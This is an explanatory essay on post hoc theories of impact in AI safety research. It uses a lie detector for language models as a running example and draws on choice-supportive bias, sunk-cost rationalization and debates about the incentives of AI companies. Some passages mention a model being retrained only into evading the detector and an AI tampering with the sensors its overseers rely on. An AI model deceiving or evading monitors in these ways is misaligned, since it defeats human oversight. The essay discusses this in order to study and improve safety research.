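# Post hoc theories of impact: when AI safety research is justified after it has been chosen

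## What is a theory of impact, and when is it post hoc?

A theory of impact is an account of how a piece of research, such as a tool for looking inside a model or a test that a company runs before a launch, should lead step by step to a good outcome. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, that outcome is usually a lower risk of catastrophe. An older name for this, "theory of change", comes from the evaluation of social programmes. TASO's *Theory of Change Briefing Impact evaluation small cohorts* traces the term to discussions of how to evaluate complex programmes. It cites the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss, who suspected that these programmes were hard to evaluate largely because nobody had properly spelled out how they should work.

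A theory of impact is post hoc when its author wrote it after choosing the project for other reasons. For example, the researcher may have found the problem interesting or already had the right software. The theory may still be true, and it may guide the rest of the project better than the original reason would. But a reader who sees it at the top of a grant application will usually assume it is why the researcher chose the project.

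### From a result to an outcome

Suppose some researchers build a detector for deceptive outputs. It reads a language model's internal activity while the model answers questions, and scores how likely each answer is to be a lie. A company's release team runs the detector on every new model. If more than 1% of the answers score above a threshold, the team blocks the launch and sends the model back for further training.

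| Part | In the example | Assumptions that join it to the next part |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A score that separates deceptive answers from honest ones | The score still works on a new model, and the team sees it before launch day |
| Decision-maker | The release team | The team trusts the score and has the authority to act on it |
| Changed decision | The team blocks a launch that it would otherwise have approved | Retraining removes the deception and does not just teach the model to get past the detector |
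| Outcome | Users never meet the deceptive model | |

Each such chain is a pathway, and a theory of impact can contain several. The same detector might also help scientists study how deception arises in training, which would be a second pathway involving different people.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Theory of Change*, a guide for people who run and evaluate development programmes, treats every arrow in such a chain as a set of assumptions. It criticises a chain that goes straight from "training" to "higher income" without mentioning the knowledge people gain or the skills they apply. Going straight from "we understand models better" to "AI is safer" is the equivalent jump in AI safety.

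Writing the assumptions down also shows how much they lower the probability of the whole pathway. If the detector's builders split theirs into four and give each a 70% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, the pathway has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Every further detail can only lower that figure. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, an essay on planning safety work, accepts this but still recommends being specific. A concrete story is a poor forecast, but other people can criticise it and its author can improve it. A researcher who cannot come up with even one has reason to worry about the project.

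In an example similar to the detector, the essay's author imagines joining the team that tests for biological risks at a leading AI company. The tests don't make any system safer by themselves, so they help only if they reveal a danger and the company's leaders respond by holding back a model, slowing down or adding protections. The author considers the company's willingness to respond the biggest assumption, and the value of taking the job depends heavily on it.

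"Result" is meant broadly here. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes a two-stage model in which research supplies assets that decision-makers, such as chief executives, diplomats or heads of state, later use. An asset can be a written answer or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker already trusts. Dafoe roughly estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of research on AI governance comes from assets other than the written product. A project can therefore have a sound theory of impact even if nobody acts on its paper, as long as somebody can say who will later rely on the people it trained, and for what.

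### The detector's vocabulary

The detector comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes the aim as working out why AI models do what they do and how they accomplish it.

One of the field's best-known tools is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. A model's activity at one point in its processing is a long list of numbers, *x*. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a stock of fixed patterns:

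*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern, called a feature, each *f* is that feature's current strength, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and also penalises non-zero strengths, so that only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once. Neither penalty measures whether a person can recognise what a feature stands for. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be understandable, and a theory of impact for SAEs has to assume this.

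The release team's questions are an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most evaluations are meant to inform a decision, often about release.

A baseline is the simplest existing method for the same job. For the detector, it might be a second language model that reads the answers and flags suspicious ones. If the baseline catches the same lies, the detector doesn't change any decisions, however well it works. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, noted in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat "black-box" methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend starting with simple methods and designing new ones only after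 those fail.

Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to check their progress on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. The detector's builders may ultimately care about a future model that lies skilfully and unprompted, but for now they can instruct a current model to lie in a bargaining game and count the lies they catch. When choosing a task, Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success at it would convince you that you had moved towards the real goal.

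People can reason about what to work on in two directions. Backchaining means starting from the desired outcome and working backward, step by step, through what would have to happen first, until reaching something a person could do now. The essay on specific stories backchains from avoiding human extinction to research on cheaper monitoring of AI systems, since companies are more likely to adopt safeguards that cost less. Forward-chaining means starting from a finding or technique and pursuing whatever it makes possible. Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes using both in the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, calling them "top-down" and "bottom-up".

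The finished text may not show whether a researcher used forward-chaining or backchaining, because they can pick a project by forward-chaining, work out how it might help, and then write the steps in the opposite order.

### Late, inert, embellished, false

Critics of a theory of impact may be making any of four complaints, which are easy to confuse. A theory is late if its author wrote it after the research was chosen. It is inert if discovering that it was wrong would not change that choice. It is embellished if its author knows that it overstates the case for the research, and false if it is wrong about how the world works.

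Lateness is the least damaging of these problems, because a reason found late can still change how the project is done. Suppose a student starts on the deception detector because a previous project left behind a large set of labelled lies. Four months in, the student learns from the release team that it would ignore any tool that often flags honest answers as lies. The student drops the planned experiments on sensitivity, spends the rest of the year reducing false alarms, and agrees to give up if the false alarm rate is still above one in a thousand by December. That agreement sets a stop condition, which is a result named in advance that would end or redirect a project.

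When an interviewer asked when the theory of change comes in, Perez replied that for some projects it comes during the work. Perez may spend a day on quick experiments, write up the results with a motivation, and send the document to colleagues, whose comments help decide whether to continue. Trying a direction that fails takes little work at that speed, sometimes only a few messages to a model. This is one researcher's account of a personal habit, but it shows that a motivation written after the first experiments can still affect whether a project continues.

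An inert reason, by contrast, can come before the work and be correct. Suppose another researcher writes down the release-team pathway before starting, believes it, and is right about every step. But the researcher's supervisor has a two-year grant for detectors, and the work would continue unchanged if the release team disbanded.

A researcher embellishes a theory of impact by claiming more than they know. For example, an application might say that the detector "will inform launch decisions" when the release team has agreed only to one phone call. A more modest claim may still be true, and the researcher may be working towards it. Dafoe points out that grants give researchers an incentive to tell a compelling and concrete story about the value of their intended work, but this incentive isn't evidence that any particular applicant embellished.

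A reason can be false even if researchers held it sincerely from the start and let it guide all their work. The detector's builders might plan everything around the release team, then find that the tool reacts to fiction and role-play and misses actual lies. Something milder happened to the DeepMind interpretability team with SAEs. Nanda and colleagues had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and the team had been using that prediction in its work. It mostly proved wrong, and results like this one contributed to the team's change of direction.

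A person rationalizes a choice, in these terms, when they give a reason that did not lead them to it and would not reverse the choice if that reason failed. They can do this sincerely, and the reason they give can even be true.

### The counterfactual test

One question separates the inert reasons from the working ones: if somebody showed that this pathway fails, would the project stop or change?

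The student with the labelled lies would have failed this test in the first month, when no pathway existed, but passes it in the fifth. The researcher with the two-year grant fails it throughout. The test therefore concerns the role a reason plays now, not where the reason came from or whether it is true.

A project with several pathways is harder to judge, because it can sensibly lose one and carry on, perhaps with less money or different experiments. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote in 2022, lists 19 reasons for doing interpretability, and he later favoured keeping many reasons in mind over reasoning back from a single fragile one. That is a reasonable way to work under uncertainty, but it makes the test slower to apply, since losing any one reason need not end the project. A post hoc theory is suggested more strongly when a project loses one pathway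 after another but keeps the same experiments and changes only the opening paragraph of each paper.

Funders sometimes use a related question. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance suggests asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. That question is about what decision-makers would do with a finding. A project can pass it and still fail the counterfactual test, which is about what the researchers would do if they learned that decision-makers will not act.

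Almost anyone who is asked hypothetically will say that they would stop, so commitments made beforehand are more informative. One researcher's plan, *My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)*, lists events that would change the work. A global pause in AI development would shift effort towards the harder of two problems. A breakthrough in augmenting researchers' abilities would mean dropping everything to get augmented and then starting the assessment again. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* also allows for a change of course. A footnote says that the answer to how a day's work helps is sometimes "It doesn't", in which case the researcher can decide whether to pivot.

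### Who asks for a theory of impact

Scientists in many fields have to explain what their work is for, but the demand is unusually strong in AI safety because the field defines itself by an outcome far from the daily work. Researchers running a cancer trial can count survivors, while a successful safety project helps prevent a catastrophe, possibly years later. A funder deciding today has little to go on beyond the applicant's argument and record.

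Funders therefore ask applicants for the argument. Open Philanthropy lists theory of change first among its criteria for AI governance grants, and also asks whether the theory justifies the proposed activities. In its 2025 call for technical research, with roughly $40 million to spend, it warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own motivations. ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, is more flexible. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, it prefers a clear theory of change but will support sufficiently promising work whose case is vaguer.

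Training programmes teach researchers to write theories of impact. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), an assignment for newcomers paired with experienced mentors, gave 40 of its 100 points to the theory of change, including its key assumptions and the ways the project might fail. Participants also had to justify their choice of project. MATS wanted them to examine their projects critically, and it modelled the assignment on a grant application so that they would also learn to explain their work in a way that appeals to funders. These aims can conflict, because a participant who discovers that a key assumption is false, and that the project fails without it, has examined the project well but will struggle to make it appeal to funders.

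The timing of these requests also matters, because many reach people who already have a project. For its first round of alignment grants, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its staff helped the shortlisted applicants "sharpen their theory of change" before the final review. UK AISI's *How to apply* had already told applicants to outline pathways for impact in their first submission, but at least part of the finished theory came after the choice of project. This happened openly and with the funder's help, and it did not require anyone to be deceived.

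Researchers also ask one another this question. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes a "Theory of Change" entry in its description of pragmatic interpretability. At a workshop in the summer of 2023, the organiser of a session on model internals found that many attendees were already excited about the area, and designed an exercise to help them think through what they were aiming for and why. The write-up, *Impact stories for model internals*, records the organiser's surprise at how much the attendees' motivations differed.

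## Why do researchers write the reason after making the choice?

Many of the people at the 2023 workshop on model internals were excited about the area before anyone asked them what it was for. Starting that way is common, but it is harder to explain why people then arrive at a theory of impact that supports exactly the work they were already doing. Grant forms that require a justification are one cause, and psychologists, economists and AI safety researchers have proposed others that would operate even if nobody asked for one. The experimental evidence comes from much smaller choices, such as between art prints, jams or lotteries.

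### Liking what you chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of household products, let them choose between two of them, and then asked them to rate the products again. Ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. Psychologists call this "spreading" and have found it many times since. Izuma and Murayama, in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, give the traditional explanation that choosing something you don't like creates an uncomfortable inconsistency, called cognitive dissonance, which you remove by changing what you like. If this happens to a researcher who picks one of two equally promising projects, they will soon come to see that project as the better one, and will sincerely believe this when they write its theory of impact.

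*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that Brehm's design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed, because rankings are noisy. If someone ranks one print 7th and another 9th but then picks the 9th, they probably liked it more than their ranking suggested. It will therefore tend to rise in a second ranking, even if the act of choosing had no effect. The usual scoring method counts that correction as a change in preference.

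To test this, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places apart, which looks like Brehm's effect. But they also moved 1.75 places apart in the second group, which had not chosen yet, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In the second group, the 29 students who later picked their 7th print had moved the pair 1.14 places apart, and the 11 who later picked their 9th had moved it 3.36 places the other way. Averaged over all 40 of these students, the gap between the two prints hardly changed, so the apparent effect came from sorting them by a choice they made later.

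A second experiment, with 100 students who knew they would receive the print they chose, left more room for a real effect. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, that the theorem behind the critique is wrong as stated, although part of it can be rescued. Their finding does not affect the students' rankings.

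Other psychologists then repeated the experiment with a corrected design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that unpublished studies that found no effect explained the result. So choosing probably does change preferences, by a moderate amount.

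Choosing something may not always make people like it more. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested choices between lotteries in a large preregistered experiment with real money. They made one lottery in the first pair obviously better, so they could randomly assign whether each participant would pick or reject a particular lottery. Participants later chose that lottery about equally often whether they had picked or rejected it. This is a narrower test than Brehm's, because an obvious choice involves no trade-off and gives people little to feel uneasy about. Lotteries also have exact prizes and probabilities. Research projects are more like posters, because nobody can look up what they are worth.

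All of these choices are very small compared with choosing a research career. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes the closest comparison, an old study by Elaine Walster of choices between jobs. Four minutes after choosing, people liked the rejected job more, as if they regretted their decision. At 15 minutes they favoured the chosen one, and at 90 minutes the shift had gone. A research project lasts months or years and brings colleagues, a salary and a reputation, which could make the effect much stronger. But researchers also learn about a project by working on it, so someone who values it more after a year may just know more about it. None of the experiments described here separates the effect of learning from the effect of having chosen.

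### Defending a choice you did not make

In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed about 13% of these swaps on the spot, and no more than 26% including suspicions they mentioned afterwards. In the remaining cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had.

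*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked their favourite jam in a taste test. The experimenters secretly swapped it for a different flavour, and people then justified that one as their choice. One interpretation is that people often infer their reasons from what they appear to have chosen, much as they would explain a stranger's behaviour.

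These experiments show that people can fluently and sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, so sincerity alone is poor evidence that a stated theory of impact led to a project. They don't show that a researcher's account is wrong. A researcher who spent six weeks deciding between two projects is better able to explain the choice than someone who glanced at two faces, and can check the explanation against old emails and colleagues' memories.

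### The bottom line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, explained why the order matters in a 2007 essay called *The Bottom Line*. He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the other owner to hire a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper and then lists every sign that favours box B above it. A curious investigator would list all the signs first and write the conclusion last. The two sheets might look much the same, but the arguer's conclusion depended only on who paid, so nothing written above it afterwards can make it more likely to be true.

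The same holds for a theory of impact. Suppose one in five projects of some kind would really reduce risk, and their authors could and would write a persuasive theory for any of them. A reader who learns only that a project has a persuasive theory should still put its chance of helping at one in five. Now suppose that authors try to work out the steps and drop the project when they can't, and that this leaves a theory standing for 90% of the helpful projects and 30% of the others. The chance that a project with a theory helps is then:

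(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

A theory of impact is informative only because some projects end without one. The student with the labelled lies came up with a theory late but was prepared to drop the detector, so the conclusion was not yet settled.

Yudkowsky's argument is about how far to trust a conclusion, and readers can still check the reasons given for it. They learn something from a release team's letter promising to use the detector, whatever the author's motive for requesting it. A project picked on a hunch is as likely to be good as that person's hunches usually are, and an experienced researcher's hunches may often be good. Yudkowsky offered the argument as a caution about one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss any conclusion one dislikes.

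### When the tool already exists

A team that has spent months building something has an extra reason to find a use for it. Economists call unrecoverable money or time a sunk cost, and the standard advice is to ignore it. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) presents a mathematical model of people who take sunk costs into account.

In the model, a person takes a first action *a*₁, learns the state of the world *s*, and then takes a second action *a*₂. Their real preferences are *u*. When taking the second action they also adopt a "rationale" *v*, which is a set of preferences or beliefs that could justify what they have done, and they choose *a*₂ and *v* together to maximise:

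(1 − *γ*) × *u*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) + *γ* × [*v*(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) − max *v*(*â*₁, *â*₂, *s*)]

The first part is what they actually get. The part in square brackets compares what they did with the best they could have done from the start, knowing *s* and judging by *v*. It is zero if their actions look perfect under the rationale and negative otherwise. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about having been right.

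Suppose a team spends six months building an SAE-based lie detector, then learns that a simple baseline catches most of the same lies. The team can stop, or spend five more months on a large study using the detector. Given the news, the study is worth only four months of work, but the team could persuade itself of any value up to 15 months, for instance by arguing that future models will tell lies the baseline misses. If the team had never built the detector, its score would be 0.

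| | What the team really gets | Rationale it adopts | Bracketed term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −6 | The study is worth 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Run the study | 4 − 5 − 6 = −7 | The study is worth 11 | 0 | −7 × (1 − *γ*) |

Stopping is better by a month. But a team that stops has to admit that it wasted six months, while a team that runs the study can believe that the study is worth all eleven months spent on it. The team runs the study if *γ* is above 1/7. At *γ* = 0.2, for example, running the study scores −5.6 and stopping scores −6. The claim that the study is worth eleven months is a post hoc theory of impact, and the team adopts it because of the six months already spent, which should no longer matter.

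The team would stop, however, if another group had given it the detector for free, because stopping would then leave no mistake to explain. It would also stop if a funder had forced it to build the detector, because the six months would not have been its own choice. Eyster and colleagues make the same point with the example of a man who drives through a snowstorm to a basketball game because he paid $100 for the ticket. He would have stayed home if the ticket had been free, and losing $100 on a utility bill would not make him go.

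The range of available rationales also has to be neither too narrow nor too wide. The man can exaggerate how much he loves basketball, but if he had bought a financial option that now loses money when he uses it, he could not pretend to prefer less money. Likewise, if the team had agreed beforehand on how to measure the study's value, and could not honestly get a figure above five months, it would stop at any *γ* below 1. A team that can tell itself that every course of action would have been equally good has nothing to justify, so it also stops.

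The model makes testable predictions, such as that a team that inherits a tool will drop it more readily than the team that chose to build it. Eyster and colleagues did not test the model on researchers, and their high-stakes example is an anecdote from 1978, when a senior Irish Republican Army leader said that virtually nothing had been achieved but that giving up would mean admitting that people had died for nothing. A team may also have a legitimate reason to continue with a tool it has already built. The next study now takes five months instead of eleven, so running it would be correct if it were really worth eight months of work. An outsider who sees only that the team carried on can't tell whether it did so for this reason or to justify its earlier choice.

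### Who stays, and what they avoid

A field can fill up with convenient theories of impact even if nobody in it is biased. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, December 2024) describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. He has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens many times, most of the people left will be working on whatever produces results quickly.

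Bob need not deceive himself for this to happen. His results gave him a reason to stay and write his theory of impact, while Alice left and hers did not survive. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but under this model their popularity is not evidence of that.

Wentworth extends the idea to companies by imagining a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. Two advisers offer different accounts of the danger. One rules out racing and the other, read loosely, allows it, so the second becomes company policy whether the executive is cynical or sincere.

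The second model does involve self-deception. Carol also starts working on latent knowledge, and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a moment whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. Wentworth thinks this flinch comes first and the justifications follow. Carol may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that the easier version is still useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems that can solve the rest. Most often, in Wentworth's view, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

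If one of these justifications fails, Wentworth expects Carol to find another. If so, the failure of any one justification would not change what she does. This also makes the model hard to test, because any defence she offers can count as another rationalization. Wentworth admits to speculating about how researchers think, and assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems.

One commenter replied that Carol's first two statements describe standard methods for solving hard problems, and that the third can be a reasonable priority. Engineers often make progress by adding assumptions and solving an easier version, provided that they return to the hard one. The commenter guessed that alignment researchers have lost about as much by persisting with hard but doomed problems as by avoiding hard problems. The commenter's example was decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent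 should choose, which they estimated once took about 30% of researchers' time, though they asked for corrections to the figure. If the guess is right, working on a hard problem doesn't protect researchers from rationalizing, since they can rationalize staying with it as easily as leaving it.

One participant in the discussion had often explained to researchers why their approach could not solve alignment. The researchers usually agreed, but then said that the work was still valuable as part of a larger solution or a step towards something better. It seemed to this participant that they were protecting the belief "my research is high value", and that their account of how it would help could change freely. A second participant said that this matched about half of their own experience.

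"Part of a larger solution" can be a good theory of impact, but the first participant pointed out that researchers who don't know what the other parts are have no reason to expect theirs to fit. All of this rests on the impressions of people who disagreed with the research they were describing. Nobody asked the researchers for their side or counted how often they switched justifications.

### Inside the companies

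A company can also want work for commercial reasons while its researchers justify it on grounds of safety. Ngo (2026), who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *What just happened?* that this happened at both companies and at Anthropic over the previous decade. In his account, the field came to judge research by its expected effect on how AI turns out, and there are so many possible futures that people can nearly always find one in which their preferred project helps.

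Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers presented it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. It also helped turn language models into products that people wanted to use. Ngo remembers a colleague at OpenAI presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as safety work, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. That argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, and much of the work went into ChatGPT.

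Ngo is especially critical of "overhang" arguments, which hold that if AI progress slows while unused computing power or ideas pile up, later progress will come in a sudden and dangerous jump, so some acceleration now is good for safety. Ngo thinks people applied this to whatever they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back. One defender replied that Ngo had misunderstood the claim, arguing that with an earlier start, less computing power is available when AI reaches any given level, so the world passes through the most dangerous levels more slowly. If the defender is right, the argument was at least a serious one, and the fact that it suited AI companies doesn't show that anyone adopted it for that reason.

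Ngo's evidence is strongest where he describes himself. He writes that prestige, money and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he recalls flinching from doubts about what its leadership told him. He is often less certain about other people. For instance, he says he doesn't know which of the people who wrote Anthropic's first paper sincerely believed they were helping alignment more than capabilities.

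Replies from people who were there partly support Ngo's account. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembered arguing at the time that the honesty case for WebGPT was obviously not a good theory of impact. The researcher thought Ngo had described many of the dynamics correctly, but did not recognise their own reasoning in them.

Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described pressure in the opposite direction. The company steered researchers who were asked about existential risk towards calling such talk alarmist and changing the subject to health or climate. The safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from the middle layers of the organisation, not from the top. Ngo recalls that people inside DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than the company's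 existing approach, though he thinks they were mostly finding reasons for what they already wanted to do.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, defended the research itself. He thought RLHF was the right thing to study first, because without a simple baseline nobody could tell what more elaborate methods added. He agreed that he would have made similar choices to the researchers Ngo criticised, and said he would change course if their work had made things worse overall. But he wanted the benefits counted as well as the harms, and he noted that such counting is biased because people can observe the effects of what they did more easily than the effects of holding back.

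Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gave an example of that bias. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways of making language models more capable, including giving them space to write out intermediate steps. It decided not to publish them and worked on theory instead. Researchers get little credit for papers they don't publish, and the group had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Kulveit thinks that such incentives gradually change what people believe, so that someone in a well-paid job comes to see the work as harmless or helpful without consciously trading safety for money. This combines Wentworth's two models, since the rewards affect both who stays and what they think.

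Another commenter thought that motivated reasoning explained less than Ngo claimed. People who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment work themselves will worry less about making those systems more capable. This conclusion follows from their assumption, though critics will find it suspiciously convenient. Ngo based his case on how skewed the arguments looked and how little their authors revised them after ChatGPT. He did not claim he could show that any careful accounting would find more harm than good.

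Two corrections in the discussion show how hard it is to infer motives from the record. Ngo had taken the publication of an influential OpenAI paper on how models improve with scale as a sign that its senior author was unwilling to hold anything back. He withdrew the claim after learning that the company had kept the paper private for about six months and that, according to one commenter's source, the author had opposed publishing it. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the companies, had praised one of OpenAI's early RLHF papers when it came out. Ngo said this surprised him and moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looked bad only in hindsight.

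## Which signs separate a rationalization from a working theory of impact?

People who infer a researcher's motives from the public record can easily get them wrong, as Ngo did over OpenAI's delayed paper. It is safer to examine the theory of impact and how its authors use it. Five signs suggest a rationalization. A reader can spot three in a single statement: no result could count against the pathway, it has no decision-maker, or it stops at "understanding". The other two appear over time, when authors repeat the same statement whatever they find, or replace each failed pathway with a new one and carry on as before.

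All five signs can have innocent explanations. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence, and that alignment theory is such a field. This applies to critics too, since someone who dislikes a project may see signs of rationalization everywhere in it. For each sign, there is a question a reader can ask the researchers before drawing a conclusion.

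### No result could count against it

Suppose the builders of the deception detector write that their results "will advance the science of deception". If the detector works, they will have shown that lies leave traces inside a model, and if it fails, that lies are hard to detect. Either finding may advance the science, but because both outcomes count as success, no result could give the builders a reason to stop.

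A claim that nobody has tried to refute can also look better supported than it is. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Sam Marks gives the example of saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. A map for a photograph of a bird might pick out its outline, eye and beak, which looks convincing. But in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the maps looked just as good, apparently because they were tracing edges. The maps may still have uses, since a colleague later told Marks of researchers who had used them to discover that some of their images had the labels written on them.

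*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often ask what a part of a model "does" without defining what they are trying to measure, and that structure no more meaningful than a random baseline can then score well even on a well-designed metric.

The innocent explanation is that the work is at an early stage and the researchers don't yet know which results matter. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science at the London School of Economics (LSE), gave a reason to be patient with such work. LSE's *Science and pseudoscience overview and transcript* explains that he thought good theories stand out by predicting surprising new facts, such as the return of Halley's comet, even though every theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples". A researcher who gave up at the first bad result would never make progress. But PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* records the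 philosopher Paul Feyerabend's objection that Lakatos never tells scientists that they must abandon a failing programme. A project could likewise remain "early-stage" for ten years.

A reader can therefore ask researchers what they might learn in the next six months that would make them less confident. Researchers doing early work can often answer this for the next step, even if they can't for the whole pathway. The detector's builders might reply that if they can't separate lies from honest answers in one small model they have told to lie, they will doubt that lies leave a readable trace at all. Programme evaluators do something similar. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group describes listing the evidence that each link in a theory of change should have left, looking for it, and revising the theory if necessary.

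### It has no decision-maker

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability work by whether it is actionable, meaning that its insights inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise.

Suppose the detector's builders write that it "will help the AI community deploy models responsibly". They don't say who specifically would use it, so a reader can't ask those people whether they want it. If the builders had chosen the project for its effect on launches, they would probably have found out early who approves launches.

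They also need to know who will use the detector before they can decide what it should produce. Orgad and colleagues list five audiences:

| Who would act | What they might do | What they need from the research |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data, or strengthen or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, and methods for changing behaviour |
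| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Experts in other fields, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning and adjust how they work | Explanations in the terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust an answer or overrule it | A short reason in everyday language, and controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

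Research that suits one audience can be useless to another. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, and can't learn that from a list of influential pixels. Even a developer, who understands the model's design, can do little with being told that "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

Some research has no particular decision-maker because it is a public good, which many people can use without anyone having ordered it. One example is TransformerLens, a software library for examining the insides of language models. Its creators could not have listed all its future users, but they could have described them. Researchers who justify their work this way can therefore be asked who is doing this job today and what those people are missing. A library's developer might point to twenty research groups that have each written the same code. If the developer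 can only answer "everyone", they may not have looked into who needs the library.

### It stops at "understanding"

Almost any competent study of a model improves someone's understanding of it. A researcher who gives this as the reason for a project could have given it for every other project they considered, so it doesn't explain why they picked this one.

It also skips the difficult step of showing that an insight is useful. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda warns that researchers can very easily fool themselves, and that even true insights are not necessarily useful. Marks gives an extreme, invented example in which a researcher discovers that a rounding problem makes a model's internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as it should be, with no noticeable effect on anything the model does. The researcher would understand something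 about the model but could do nothing with it.

Insights that matter a little are harder to judge. Marks compares interpretability to neuroscience, which some neuroscientists once hoped would produce a reliable truth serum. As far as he knows, no drug based on neuroscience works better for this than alcohol. Neuroscientists might be one discovery or a thousand away from a better drug, and it is hard to tell which from the discoveries alone. Marks says he knows little about neuroscience and offers the comparison as an allegory.

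Marks imagines Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, explaining his work to the head of the telephone company that employed him. Shannon could say that the theory is interesting, or that it helps with other questions in information theory. Marks thinks interpretability researchers usually give the first kind of answer. He prefers a third answer, that the theory solves a problem nobody else can, even if it is only a toy problem. The company head might still ask why the toy problem matters, but the conversation can continue from there.

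One commenter thought Shannon's first answer was the best, arguing that elegance best predicts whether a theory will be widely useful. Someone replied that mathematics is full of elegant structures with no uses, so elegance is a weak reason to expect an application if nobody has found one after a reasonable time. They disagree mainly about how to predict usefulness, and a researcher could sincerely hold either view.

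Researchers may also have a next step that they can't publish. If a company uses the detector to screen its models, it may not want to reveal how, in case that helps someone evade the detector. The researchers would then write only "understanding" in public and keep the more specific purpose private. A funder can ask whether the next step has been written down and whether they may read it in confidence. This won't help an ordinary reader, who should remain unsure.

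### The statement never changes

A reader who compares a grant application with the final report can see whether the results affected the theory of impact. Suppose the detector's builders wrote in their application that it would "work on each new model the company trains". Eight months later, it fails on three of the five new models they try. If the final report contains the same sentence, the builders were probably not using their theory of impact to guide their work.

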